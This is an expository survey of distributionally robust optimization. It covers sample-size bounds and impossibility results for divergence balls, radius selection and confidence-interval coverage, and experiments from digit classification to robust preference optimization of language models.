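The first step of the proof replaces the ball by one with a cap T on the likelihood ratio. Because f(t)/t never decreases above 1, any ratio L above T satisfies

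L ≤ f(L) / (f(T)/T).

Averaging over P shows that Q assigns a total probability of at most ρT/f(T) to the outcomes with ratios above T. Lowering these ratios to T and moving the removed weight to outcomes with small ratios reduces the expected loss by at most B times that probability. With T = G(4ρB/ε), the reduction is at most ε/4.

When the ratios are capped and λ has a small floor, the dual expression has limited range and slope. Its sample average is then close to its expectation at every point of a fine grid of λ and η, and the limited slope extends this to the points in between. About B²T/ε² observations are therefore enough.

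For a chi-squared ball, T is about 8ρB/ε, which would make the required sample size grow as 1/ε³. Li improves this to 1/ε² by noting that large ratios are possible only on outcomes of small probability. Under the chi-squared constraint, E_P[L²] is at most 1 + 2ρ whatever the cap, so the reweighted losses vary much less than the cap alone guarantees.

For the lower bound, let the loss be B with probability

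p = (ε/B) / G(ρB/(2ε)),

and 0 otherwise. For small ε, the ball can raise the probability of the loss to ε/B, so the worst case is at least ε. If n is at most 1/(2p), at least half of all samples contain no loss of B, and they look exactly like samples from a distribution in which that loss is impossible. Any method therefore has an error of at least ε/2, with probability at least 1/4, for one of the two distributions.

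Ignoring logarithmic factors, and with the radius fixed, the results are:

| Ball | Observations that suffice for an error of ε, for every P |
|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | B²/(αε²) |
| Cressie-Read, k > 1 | (B/ε)^max(2, k/(k − 1)) |
| KL and Jeffreys | (B/ε)² · exp(4ρB/ε) |
| Total variation, squared Hellinger, reverse KL, Neyman chi-squared | no number |

The CVaR and Cressie-Read rates match lower bounds. The Cressie-Read rate is Duchi and Namkoong's rate solved for n. The CVaR rate has a factor of 1/α because only about αn observations fall in the worst fraction α of the sample.

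### The exponential cost of a KL ball

For KL, f(t)/t is log t − 1 + 1/t. It reaches y only when t is about e^(y+1), so the cap grows exponentially in y. Li's lower bound for KL is of order (B/ε)·exp(ρB/(2ε)), far below the upper bound. With ρ = 0.25, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the exponent is 12.5 in the lower bound and 100 in the upper bound.

Li's lower bound uses only half of the radius on the rare loss, for simplicity. Setting the worst-case probability of a bad event to q = ε/B in the earlier equation and solving for the nominal probability p gives about (ε/B)·exp(−1 − ρB/ε). The exponent in the lower bound can therefore rise from ρB/(2ε) to ρB/ε, which narrows the gap.

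The next table applies the same calculation to three balls of radius 0.25, with B = 1. Each entry is 1/(2p), where p is the probability at which a rare loss of 1 has a worst-case expectation of exactly ε. At any sample size up to that entry, the plug-in value is 0 and its error is ε with probability at least 1/2.

| Error ε | Chi-squared | Cressie-Read, k = 1.5 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 | 54 | 150 |
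| 0.05 | 120 | 270 | 3,900 |
| 0.02 | 670 | 3,000 | 18 million |
| 0.01 | 2,600 | 20,000 | 10 trillion |

All three divergences need little data for an accuracy of 0.1. At 0.01, KL needs more data than any dataset could provide if the estimate must be reliable for every possible P. A smaller radius greatly reduces this requirement because the exponent depends only on ρB/ε. For example, an error of 0.01 at a KL radius of 0.025 gives the same exponent as an error of 0.1 at a radius of 0.25.

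### When no sample size is enough

For a sublinear generator such as that of total variation, f(t)/t approaches a finite limit, and the rare-loss argument works for arbitrarily small p. Suppose the loss is 1 with probability 0.0001 and 0 otherwise, and the total variation radius is 0.25. The worst-case distribution moves a probability of 0.25 to the loss of 1, so the true worst-case expected loss is 0.2501.

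A sample of 5,000 contains no loss of 1 with probability 0.9999^5000, or about 0.61. All its losses are then 0, so every reweighting has an expected loss of 0 and the plug-in value is 0. In the other 39% of samples, the plug-in value is just over 0.25. By comparison, the estimate of the ordinary expected loss from the same 5,000 observations has a typical error of 0.00014.

With 46,000 observations, 99% of samples contain the loss of 1 and the estimate is accurate for this P, but no sample size works for every P. For any n, some distribution gives a loss of 1 with probability 1/(2n). At least half of the samples of size n from that distribution contain only zeros, and in those samples the plug-in value is again too low by 0.25.

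No other method can avoid the problem. In a second distribution where a loss of 1 is impossible, every sample consists of zeros and the true worst case over the restricted ball is 0. If a method's answer for a sample of 5,000 zeros is below 0.125, it is wrong by more than 0.125 for the 61% of samples from the first distribution that are all zeros. If its answer is 0.125 or more, it is wrong by at least 0.125 for every sample from the second. Li proves a general version for all sublinear generators that are finite near 1.

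The difficulty is a jump in the true worst case. When the probability of the loss of 1 rises from exactly zero to any positive number, however small, the worst case at radius 0.25 jumps from 0 to at least the following value:

| Divergence | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| Neyman chi-squared | 0.33 |
| Total variation | 0.25 |
| Reverse KL | 0.22 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.12 |

No finite sample is enough to distinguish a probability of zero from a sufficiently small one. For chi-squared and KL, the worst case falls to 0 as the probability does, though very slowly for KL.

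### Supplying the largest loss instead of estimating it

The jump occurs only because the restricted ball excludes outcomes that have probability zero under P. Under the generalized definition, the total variation worst case is about 0.25 whether a loss of 1 has nominal probability 0.0001 or zero, as long as the analyst lists that loss as possible.

For a sample of 5,000 zeros, the earlier total variation formula with largest possible loss B = 1 gives a plug-in value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, which differs from the true value by 0.0001. The sample is now needed only to estimate the CVaR at level 0.75, which takes a multiple of B²/ε² observations for any P. Li notes that the proof by capping ratios extends to the other sublinear generators under the generalized definition, with sample sizes that do not depend on P.

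The estimate is then only as accurate as the analyst's value of B, and a sample of zeros can't show that this value is wrong. The generalized definition works well for losses such as classification errors, where B is known because the loss can only be 0 or 1, but for financial losses or repair costs B may be mostly a guess.

### Ordinary convergence for a fixed distribution

The slow rates are worst-case rates over all distributions. For each sample size n, the hard case is a distribution with a loss that occurs with probability around 1/n. This distribution changes as n grows, whereas a real data source has one fixed distribution.

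For a fixed P0, Duchi and Namkoong show that the plug-in value of a decision converges to the true worst case with probability 1 if E[f*(|ℓ|)] is finite. This condition holds for every bounded loss over a KL or chi-squared ball. For a chi-squared ball, it also holds for unbounded losses with a finite second moment. If the loss is convex, the plug-in decisions also converge to the set of truly optimal ones under further conditions.

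They then prove that the error of the plug-in decision, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. Its covariance matrix is

V · Cov(L·∇ℓ) · V,

where L is the worst-case likelihood ratio at the optimal decision θ*, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss there, and V is the block for θ in the inverse of the second-derivative matrix of the dual objective in θ, λ and η. At radius zero L would be 1, and the formula would reduce to the usual one for empirical risk minimization. Both V and the covariance can be estimated from the sample, so the theorem gives confidence intervals for the parameters of a robust model.

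The theorem requires f to grow at least as fast as t^k for some k > 1, which excludes KL. It also requires a unique optimum and a dual objective that is smooth and curved around it. These conditions can fail in simple cases, such as the earlier example of a fair 0-or-1 loss with a chi-squared radius of 0.5. The plug-in error in that example shrinks as 1/√n, but its limiting distribution is one-sided because the plug-in value can be too low but never too high.

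For KL balls, Blanchet and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for the plug-in value of a treatment rule. The constant in such a theorem depends on P. For a two-valued loss and large n, the error in the plug-in value is approximately the error in the observed frequency times the slope of the worst case as a function of p. With a KL radius of 0.25, this gives:

| Probability p of a loss of 1 | True worst case | Standard deviation of the plug-in value for large n | Average number of observations per loss of 1 |
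|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.838 | 0.41/√n | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.47/√n | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.048 | 0.77/√n | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.027 | 2.6/√n | 1 million |
| 0.00000001 | 0.019 | 12.9/√n | 100 million |

Every row has the usual 1/√n rate, but the constant grows without limit as p falls, and the approximation becomes accurate only once the sample contains many losses of 1. A sample of 10,000 is ample for the first two rows, but in the last two it almost always gives a plug-in value of 0.

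The same distinction applies to total variation. For the distribution with p = 0.0001, the plug-in value from 5 million observations has a standard deviation of about 0.000004, but no sample size works for every P. In practice, you cannot tell from the data which case applies, because a sample without rare losses looks the same whether such losses are impossible or too rare to have occurred.

### Bounds that use the smallest probability

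One way to get a usable bound is to assume that no possible outcome is too rare. Let p_min be the smallest positive probability that P gives to any outcome. Once n is a large enough multiple of 1/p_min, the sample very probably contains every possible outcome in roughly the right proportions.

Research on robust reinforcement learning uses this assumption widely. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a sequence of actions, each of which earns a reward and moves the agent to a new state at random. In the robust version, the probabilities of moving between states can be anywhere in a ball around nominal ones, which the agent estimates from a simulator. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study KL and Cressie-Read balls whose radius limits the total divergence over all the actions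 available in a state. They prove that the total number of simulated moves needed is at most of order

S·A / ((1 − γ)⁴ · p_min · ε²),

up to logarithms, for S states, A actions and a discount factor γ, which is the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. The bound holds at every radius, and its dependence on ε is the ordinary 1/ε² even for KL.

They justify the term p_min by noting that the error can shrink slowly without it. A 2020 paper by the same four researchers as the treatment-rule study had shown that, with no lower limit on the probabilities, the KL error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/β) for any β ≥ 2. Blanchet and colleagues also state that about 1/ε² records are enough to learn a treatment rule within ε of the best one, at any KL radius. Such a bound can hold only for reward distributions that exclude the rare-loss cases.

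In a simulated inventory problem, Li, Wang and Si found that the error fell in proportion to 1/√n for both KL and chi-squared balls of radius 1/6. Demand in each period was between 0 and 4 units, and the least likely values had probability 0.1, so a few dozen observations would usually include every value. The simulation confirms the rate in an easy case but does not test the dependence on p_min.

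For continuous data, p_min is zero or undefined, and Li points out that bounds of this kind apply only to finite sets of outcomes. Even with finitely many outcomes, p_min has to come from outside knowledge of the process, because the rarest outcomes are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

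## Shrinking the radius to bound the true expected loss

The plug-in formula with a fixed radius estimates the worst case R_f(P0), which guards against a future distribution that differs from the past one. If the radius is instead proportional to 1/n, the formula gives an upper bound on the ordinary expected loss E_P0[ℓ] and guards only against an unrepresentative sample.

### The size of the radius

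For a smooth generator and a small radius, the worst case exceeds the sample mean by about √(2ρ)·σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss. The sample mean typically differs from the true expected loss by σ/√n. The two are of similar size when ρ is proportional to 1/n. With σ = 1 and 10,000 observations, the sampling error is about 0.01, while a ball of radius 0.25 adds about 0.7. Nearly all of that margin protects against a change in the distribution and is unnecessary if the distribution stays the same.

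Blanchet and Shapiro (2023), in *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the limiting behaviour for every rate at which the radius can shrink. If the radius shrinks faster than 1/n, the ball has no effect in the limit. At the rate 1/n, it adds a term of the same order as the sampling error, and at any slower rate this term dominates the sampling error. They note that the common recommendation to make the ball large enough to contain P0 with high probability typically leads to a slower rate. They advise using such a radius only if the future environment may differ substantially from the observed one.

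With a radius of order 1/n, the plug-in decisions converge to the decisions with the lowest true expected loss. Duchi and colleagues prove this under little more than the usual conditions for empirical risk minimization. With a fixed radius, the plug-in decisions converge to the minimizers of the true worst-case expected loss.

### Empirical likelihood

Art Owen's empirical likelihood method, published in 1988, gives a confidence interval for a mean without assuming a shape for the distribution. Suppose a reweighting gives observation i the weight w_i. The likelihood of the sample is the product of these weights, which is largest when every weight is 1/n. Dividing by this maximum gives the relative likelihood of the reweighting, which is the product of the n·w_i and is at most 1.

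Let Λ(μ) be the largest relative likelihood of any reweighting with mean μ. Owen proved that if the variance is finite and positive, the distribution of −2 log Λ(μ0) at the true mean μ0 approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom as the sample size grows. A variable with this distribution, which is that of a squared standard normal, is at most 3.841 with probability 95%. The 95% interval therefore contains every μ for which −2 log Λ(μ) is at most 3.841.

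For the five losses 0 to 4, the most likely reweighting with a mean of 3 has weights 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.52. Its relative likelihood R is about 0.25, and −2 log R is about 2.7, so 3 lies in the interval.

Since the relative likelihood equals e^(−nD), where D is the reverse KL divergence from the empirical distribution, the condition on μ limits the divergence to at most 3.841/(2n). *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) uses this equivalence. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest expected loss over the reverse KL ball of that radius. For the five losses, the radius is 0.384 and the interval is 0.84 to 3.16, although five observations are too few for the chi-squared approximation to be reliable.

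### Choosing the radius from a chi-squared quantile

Duchi and colleagues extend Owen's result from the reverse KL divergence to every f-divergence whose generator is smooth near 1, and from a mean to the smallest expected loss that any decision can achieve. The upper endpoint of their confidence interval is the smallest plug-in value over all decisions, and the lower endpoint is the smallest expected loss over all decisions and all distributions in the ball.

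Let q be a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With generators scaled so that f″(1) = 1, the radius is

ρ = q/(2n).

Duchi and colleagues scale their generators so that f″(1) = 2, which makes their radius q/n. The mean-plus-standard-deviation formula then gives an upper bound of

sample mean + √(2ρ)·s = sample mean + s·√(q/n),

where s is the sample standard deviation. By the central limit theorem, the true mean exceeds this bound with a probability close to that of a standard normal variable exceeding √q. For a two-sided 95% interval, √q must be 1.96, so q is 3.841. A one-sided 95% bound needs only √q = 1.645, so q is 2.706, which is the 90% quantile of the chi-squared distribution.

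For n = 100 and s = 1, the one-sided radius is 2.706/200 = 0.0135, and the margin is √(2 × 0.0135) = 0.1645. The usual normal approximation gives the same margin, 1.645 × 1/√100. For a chi-squared ball, the formula is exact unless some observed loss is more than about six standard deviations below the mean. Other divergences give slightly different margins if the losses are skewed. With a skewness of 2, as for an exponential distribution, the margin is about 0.174 for KL and 0.183 for reverse KL. These differences shrink as 1/n, faster than the margin, so all smooth divergences have the same limiting confidence level.

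Unlike the normal approximation, the ball does not require a variance estimate. Its bounds stay within the range of the observed losses, so the lower bound on a nonnegative loss is never negative. When the loss is convex in the decision, computing the upper endpoint is a convex minimization problem. Computing the lower endpoint generally is not, but Duchi and colleagues show that one can instead fix the decision found by empirical risk minimization and compute its lowest expected loss over the ball, without changing the limiting coverage.

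The interval for a fixed decision requires only independent observations with a finite variance. Duchi and colleagues also assume, for the optimal value, a bounded set of decisions, a loss that changes at a limited rate with the decision, and a unique optimal decision. Under these conditions, the upper bound also covers the true expected loss of the plug-in decision with the same limiting probability, because that loss exceeds the optimum by much less than 1/√n.

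### Where the coverage falls short

The uniqueness condition matters because of the optimizer's curse. Suppose two decisions have the same true expected loss and their losses are independent. The upper endpoint is the lower of their two 95% upper bounds, so it holds only if both bounds do, which happens with probability 0.95² ≈ 90%. To make the bounds hold for every decision at once, Lam replaces q with a quantile of the largest of a set of squared normal variables, one for each decision, whose correlations are estimated from the sample. For a two-sided interval and two independent decisions, this raises q from 3.84 to 5.00. q must be larger when the decisions are more varied.

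Dependence between observations also lowers the coverage. If positive correlation over time doubles the variance of the sample average, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only 83% of the time. Duchi and colleagues correct for this by splitting the data into consecutive blocks and using the variation between the blocks' bounds.

Their simulations compared intervals from chi-squared balls with ordinary normal intervals at a nominal level of 95%. The problems were choosing a portfolio of 20 assets, ordering several products, and estimating the CVaR of a heavy-tailed variable. The table gives the percentage of simulations in which the interval contained the true optimal value.

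| Problem and interval | n = 20 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, ball | 75 | 91 | 95 | 96 |
| Portfolio, normal | 89 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| Orders, ball | 30 | 78 | 93 | 95 |
| Orders, normal | 91 | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Heavy-tailed CVaR, ball | 29 | 46 | 53 | 67 |
| Heavy-tailed CVaR, normal | 100 | 100 | 98 | 95 |

With heavy tails, the interval from the ball reached 94% coverage only at 100,000 observations. The normal intervals had coverage closer to 95% in most of the small samples, despite the ball's theoretical advantages.

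Rare losses also lower the coverage. If the loss is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, a sample of 100 contains only zeros 37% of the time. The ball's upper bound and the normal one are both 0 for such a sample, so neither can cover the true expected loss of 0.01 more than 63% of the time.

### Covering a number instead of a distribution

A continuous P0 lies outside every restricted ball around a sample, but the interval still covers the true expected loss with the stated probability in the limit. The interval covers this value whenever the ball contains a distribution with the same expected loss as P0, even if that distribution is otherwise very different. Differences between the sample's frequencies and the true probabilities therefore matter for the bound only if they change the average loss.

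Ben-Tal and colleagues originally set a stronger requirement for data with k possible outcomes, choosing the radius so that the ball contains P0 with probability 95%. The k frequencies add up to 1, so k − 1 of them can vary freely, and the radius uses the chi-squared quantile with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Kuhn and colleagues note that other early work on such balls also assumed finitely many outcomes. The next table compares this radius with the two-sided radius for a single number. For 100 observations, the two-sided radius is 0.0192, which gives a margin of 0.196 when σ = 1.

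| Possible outcomes k | Radius that covers P0 | Margin at that radius | Chance that the 0.0192 ball contains P0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.20 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.31 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.41 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.151 | 0.55 | 0.01% |

For ten outcomes, the margin of 0.41 is more than four standard errors, so it covers the true expected loss of one decision about 99.996% of the time, compared with the 95% requested.

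Lam observed this in simulations of a newsvendor who orders 30 papers and has 30 observations of demand. With the larger radius, the reverse KL interval covered the true expected loss in 99.6% of runs when demand had five possible values, and in all runs when it had ten or more. With the one-degree radius, coverage was 94% to 95%. For continuous demand, where the ball never contains P0, coverage with this radius rose from 92% with 20 observations to 94.5% with 50.

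The advantage of the larger radius is that, if the ball contains P0, the bound holds for every decision and every loss function at once. The smaller radius is valid only for a decision fixed in advance, or for a family of decisions after an adjustment like Lam's.

### An exponentially small chance of failure

A decision maker can keep the radius fixed at r and ask for the chance of failure to shrink exponentially, as e^(−rn), instead of fixing the confidence level at 95%. Extra data then increase the confidence rather than reducing the margin, and even a fixed radius protects against sampling error.

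The reverse KL ball is the natural choice for bounding the true expected loss. If the data come from a distribution Q, their frequencies look like P̂n with probability roughly e^(−nD), where D is the reverse KL divergence of Q from P̂n. An upper bound that fails with probability at most e^(−rn) therefore has to allow for every Q with D below r. The reverse KL ball of radius r consists of these distributions and its boundary, where D equals r.

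Bart Van Parys and co-workers turned this reasoning into an optimality theorem for finitely many outcomes. Among all upper bounds that are computed from the empirical distribution and whose failure probability decays at this rate or faster, the worst case over the ball is the lowest for every decision and every sample. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) describes this result and proves that it remains true when the bound must hold for all decisions simultaneously.

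The ball here must include distributions that give probability to possible outcomes absent from the sample. For a sample of 100 zeros where a loss of 1 is possible, a radius of log(20)/100 = 0.030 gives an upper bound of 1 − e^(−0.030) = 0.0295, whereas a ball restricted to distributions on the observed outcomes gives a bound of 0. The value 0.0295 is also the classical 95% upper limit for the probability of an event that has not occurred in 100 trials, because 0.9705^100 = 0.05.

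For an ordinary loss with σ = 1, the radius of 0.030 gives a margin of about 0.24, compared with 0.1645 for the one-sided 95% bound. The theorem compares only exponential rates of failure and leaves out factors that change more slowly, so the smaller margin does not contradict it.

### Smoothed balls

The theorem does not extend directly to continuous data, because a reverse KL ball contains only distributions that give every observation positive probability, and a continuous P0 gives each one probability zero. A bound for one fixed decision may still hold, but a bound for all decisions at once can fail when the set of decisions is rich enough.

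In an extreme case, every sample has some decision whose loss is 0 at the observed points and nearly 1 everywhere else. The true expected loss of that decision is nearly 1. Distributions in a reverse KL ball of radius 0.25 can put a weight of at most 0.22 on unobserved points, so the worst-case expected loss over the ball is at most 0.22. Liu and colleagues construct a subtler example, in which the loss is continuous in both the decision and the outcome.

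Their remedy is a smoothed divergence, which lets the empirical distribution move by a small Wasserstein or Lévy-Prokhorov distance before the KL divergence is measured. The Lévy-Prokhorov distance is small when most of the probability has to move only a little. For example, spreading each observation over a small neighbourhood produces a continuous distribution from which P0 can have a finite divergence.

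Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of the bound failing for at least one decision then shrinks at the required exponential rate, with almost no restriction on the loss function. The bound is also nearly the lowest possible, and they show that computing it is no harder than solving a Wasserstein or an f-divergence problem. The user must, however, choose a distance between outcomes.

A plain Wasserstein ball can also contain a continuous P0, but its radius can then shrink only in proportion to n^(−1/d) when the data have d > 2 dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data.

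### Whether the robust decision is better

A decision can have a valid upper bound on its loss and still be a poor decision. To judge the plug-in decision when the distribution stays the same, we need to know whether its true expected loss is lower than that of the decision from empirical risk minimization.

Suppose decision A always loses 0.5 and decision B loses 0 or 1. With 100 observations, empirical risk minimization chooses B if at most 49 of its losses are 1. A rule that compares one-sided 95% bounds chooses B only if at most 41 are. The table gives the average excess loss, which is the expected loss of the chosen decision minus that of the better one.

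| True expected loss of B | Better decision | Excess loss, empirical risk minimization | Excess loss, lowest upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | A | 0.0067 | 0.0002 |
| 0.45 | B | 0.0091 | 0.038 |

The robust rule does better when the less variable decision is the better one and worse when it is not. Duchi and Namkoong's work on variance regularization exploits the favourable case. In this example, taking q = 2 log n reduces the chance of wrongly choosing B to less than about 1/n. Empirical risk minimization has an excess loss of order 1/√n if B is worse by 1/(2√n). Lam (2021) acknowledges in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* that chi-squared balls can improve the rate from 1/√n to 1/n in some problems of this kind.

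Lam's main theorem concerns smooth problems, in which the expected loss has a rounded minimum and the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. The excess loss of empirical risk minimization is then already of order 1/n. Consider one parameter. Empirical risk minimization misses the optimum by Y/√n, where Y is approximately normal with mean zero. A ball of radius proportional to 1/n shifts the decision by a further b/√n, where b is a constant. Near the minimum, the excess loss is proportional to the squared error, which is

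(Y + b)²/n = (Y² + 2bY + b²)/n.

The term b² is never negative. Because Y and −Y are equally likely, 2bY averages zero for any given Y² and adds only variability. In the limit, the robust decision's excess loss is therefore higher on average and more variable. A smaller radius makes no difference, and a larger one makes the excess loss shrink more slowly than 1/n. Lam proves this for several parameters and any smooth f-divergence, and extends it to Wasserstein balls in one dimension and to ordinary regularization.

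Suppose we estimate the mean of an exponential variable with mean 1 under squared error. The sample mean has an average excess loss of 1/n. Using the ball for the one-sided 95% bound shifts the estimate up by about 1.16/√n, because large outcomes cause the largest losses. This shift raises the average excess loss to about (1 + 1.35)/n = 2.35/n.

A decision maker can still use the ball to report a bound by choosing the decision with empirical risk minimization and then computing its worst-case expected loss over the ball. This bound has the same limiting confidence. Minimizing the worst-case loss instead lowers the reported bound, but in a smooth problem the reduction is much smaller than the margin.

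Gotoh and colleagues value the robust decision for another reason: a small penalty reduces the variance of the loss much more than it raises the mean. Lam replies that any risk aversion belongs in the definition of the loss, and that the variance of individual losses matters little when one decision applies to many future cases. This argument is weaker for a one-time decision. Lam also makes an exception for small samples and problems with many parameters, where regularization can help considerably.

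### When a fixed radius helps

Even in a smooth problem, a robust decision can do better with additional information. In *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (August 2026), Lam and Wang study when a method reduces the average excess loss by a constant fraction, even as the sample grows. If the radius shrinks to zero, any gain is always a vanishing share of the excess loss, a result they call "no free lunch".

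A fixed radius can give a lasting gain under two conditions. First, the optimal decision must also minimize the true worst case, so the ball causes no permanent error. Second, the ball's correction must be correlated with the random error of empirical risk minimization, so it can cancel part of that error.

Estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution under squared error satisfies the first condition, because symmetry keeps the minimizer of the worst-case expected loss at the centre. For outcomes uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the sample mean has an average excess loss of 1/(3n). The robust estimate with a chi-squared ball of radius 0.4 gives the most weight to the most extreme observations, which are the most informative about the centre of such a distribution. Its average excess loss is about 1/(7n), less than half that of the sample mean.

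Under squared error, the second condition fails when the fourth moment of the noise (the part of the outcome that the true model does not explain) is exactly three times its squared variance, as it is for normal noise. Lam and Wang's results for linear regression cover both the worst case over a chi-squared ball and the optimistic version, which uses the best distribution in the ball.

| Noise | Squared error | Absolute error |
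|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Lasting gain | Lasting gain |
| Normal | None | Lasting gain |
| Laplace | Lasting gain | None |
| Student's t, more than 4 degrees of freedom | Lasting gain | Lasting gain |
| Exponential, shifted to mean zero | None | None |

Under squared error, the worst-case decision beats empirical risk minimization only if the noise has lighter tails than a normal distribution, as uniform noise does. With heavier-tailed noise, such as Laplace or Student's t, it does worse, even when the noise is symmetric. The optimistic version improves on empirical risk minimization for these distributions because it gives outliers less weight.

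The gains depend on the symmetry being real. With the skewed exponential noise, a fixed radius moves the decision away from the optimum by an amount that does not shrink as the data grows. Lam and Wang therefore describe symmetry and similar knowledge as side information that must be correct. When it is available, they suggest estimating the best correction directly, for example by resampling the data, instead of relying on the correction made by a particular ball.

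## Training on the worst-case loss: experiments, choices and objections

Researchers usually compare an ordinary model, trained to minimize the average loss, with a robust model, trained on the same data to minimize the plug-in value at a fixed radius. They test both on a shifted population, a hard group or the largest losses.

### Simulated shifts and hidden groups

Duchi and Namkoong began with simulated data. Each point has five normally distributed inputs, and a flat boundary through the origin separates the two labels, except that a random 10% of the labels are wrong. They trained linear classifiers on 100 points, using Cressie-Read balls of radius 0.5 and orders k = 1.5, 2 and 4. They used the hinge loss, which is 0 when a prediction is right by a wide enough margin and otherwise grows linearly as the margin falls. They then rotated the true boundary by up to 180 degrees and tested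 on 100,000 new points. Without rotation, the ordinary classifier had the lowest average loss. The ranking reversed as the angle grew, and k = 1.5 did best after large rotations.

A calculation for an unlimited sample suggests that the robust classifier gains by avoiding confident errors. The ordinary classifier would have an average loss of 0.44 without rotation and 2.40 after a rotation of 180 degrees. The robust classifier for k = 2 would set all its weights to zero, so it could not tell the labels apart, but its loss would be 1 at every angle. Even small weights in the correct direction would raise its worst-case loss, because the ball can put extra probability on wrong labels far from the boundary. Weights fitted to 100 points would not be exactly zero, but the experiment measured loss rather than the share of correct labels, so it cannot show that the robust classifiers predicted better.

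One experiment tested rare events by fitting a regression to 2,000 simulated points. The effect of one input jumped whenever that input was in the top 5% of its values. As the radius of the ball rose from 0.001 to 4.5, the 90th percentile of the loss fell and the average loss rose slightly.

Another regression had 1,000 observations from two groups. The outcome was the first input plus a multiple of the second, and the multiple was 1 for the 90% majority and 0.1 for the minority. With unlimited data, ordinary training would estimate the multiple as 0.91, giving a mean squared error of 0.02 in the majority and 0.67 in the minority. An estimate of 0.55 would give 0.21 in both groups. Duchi and Namkoong compared the robust models, which had no group labels, with a method that uses the labels to protect the worse-off group. That protection is so strong that, in this problem, the method's estimate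 is the minority's value of 0.1. The robust models' average and minority losses both lay between those of ordinary training and those of this method.

### Digits, crime rates, dog breeds and photographs

Duchi and Namkoong replaced up to 10% of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with typed ones, without marking which were typed in the training data. They trained a linear classifier on features from a small neural network, using chi-squared balls with radii of up to 50. On handwritten digits, the robust models lost at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The table shows the error on typed digits. Its second column gives the smallest chi-squared radius at which the ball contains a population of only typed digits. For a typed share of p, this radius is ½(1/p − 1).

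| Typed share of training data | Radius needed | Error, ordinary model (%) | Error, radius 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none is enough | 17.35 | 16.78 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 12.14 | 10.40 |
| 0.17% | 300 | 11.05 | 9.48 |
| 1% | 50 | 6.01 | 5.18 |
| 1.67% | 30 | 5.07 | 3.82 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 2.10 | 0.61 |

The robust model removed about 70% of the errors when the ball easily contained the typed population, but only 3% when the training data held no typed digits. Adding 60 typed images per digit to the training set helped far more than the ball did. The gains varied by digit. With a typed share of 1%, the error on the digit 9 fell from 10.7% to 5.8%, while the error on 6 stayed at 8.0%. Duchi and Namkoong say that the effects were not always strong, and suspect the reason is that a test set of typed digits is not the worst case that the training guards against.

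The next task was to predict the rate of violent crime in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes. The baselines were lasso, ridge and elastic net regression, which limit the size of the coefficients to prevent overfitting. Over 50 random splits of the data, the chi-squared models had a similar or slightly higher median error and a much smaller maximum error than the baselines. Increasing the radius raised the median slowly and lowered the maximum. In this task, absolute error was both the training loss and the measure of success.

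The last task was to recognize 120 breeds of dog, with 100 training photographs per breed. A classifier succeeded if the correct breed was among its top five guesses. On the hardest breed, the robust model succeeded 17% of the time and the ordinary one 3%. Averaged over all breeds, the rates were 38% and 28%. The higher average would be surprising if robustness simply traded average performance for tail performance. Duchi and Namkoong suggest that the ball also acted as regularization. Extra weight on rare positives may have helped too, because each breed had its own yes-or-no classifier with 119 negative photographs for every positive one.

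Levy and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with about 1% typed digits and added an experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. Their main result is that random batches of 50 to 5,000 examples came within 2% of the best training objective with far fewer gradient computations than using the whole dataset at each step: 9 to 16 times fewer on the digits and 27 to 36 times fewer on ImageNet. On the digits, worst-case training lowered the loss in the worst group by 17.5% to 27% compared with ordinary training, and hardly changed the average loss and accuracy. On ImageNet, it lowered the loss in the ten worst classes by 5% to 10% and raised their accuracy by about 4 points, but it raised the average loss by up to 10% and lowered the average accuracy by about 1 point.

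On the digit data, the gains were mostly in the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a model for giving the correct label a low probability. Accuracy in the worst group improved only a little. Levy and colleagues conclude that robust training is most likely to help when the data contain distinct subgroups and the predicted probabilities themselves matter.

### Welfare programmes and language models

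Mandal tested robust treatment rules on partly simulated data based on GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme. Mandal learned the rules from some counties' data and applied them to other counties. Robust rules did better than ordinary ones when the counties differed and remained competitive when the counties did not.

Recent work applies the same idea to language models trained on preferences. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of responses to a prompt, with a label for the preferred one, and trains the model to make that response more likely. The model's users may have different preferences from the people who labelled the data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the average loss over the pairs with its worst case over a KL ball or a Wasserstein ball. They fine-tuned three Llama models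 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using preferences from an automatic scoring model rather than from people, and evaluated them on different scoring criteria from those used in training. The robust versions consistently did better than the standard method under this shift, which is some evidence that the approach works for models of this size. The experiments do not show how well the ball matches differences between real groups of users.

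Xu and colleagues also describe a parallel method with total variation balls, and another that uses distributional robustness against noisy preference labels.

### Choosing the divergence and the radius

Duchi and Namkoong consider how to choose the divergence and radius an open question. They offer two heuristics, both of which use variation within the available data as a proxy for future change.

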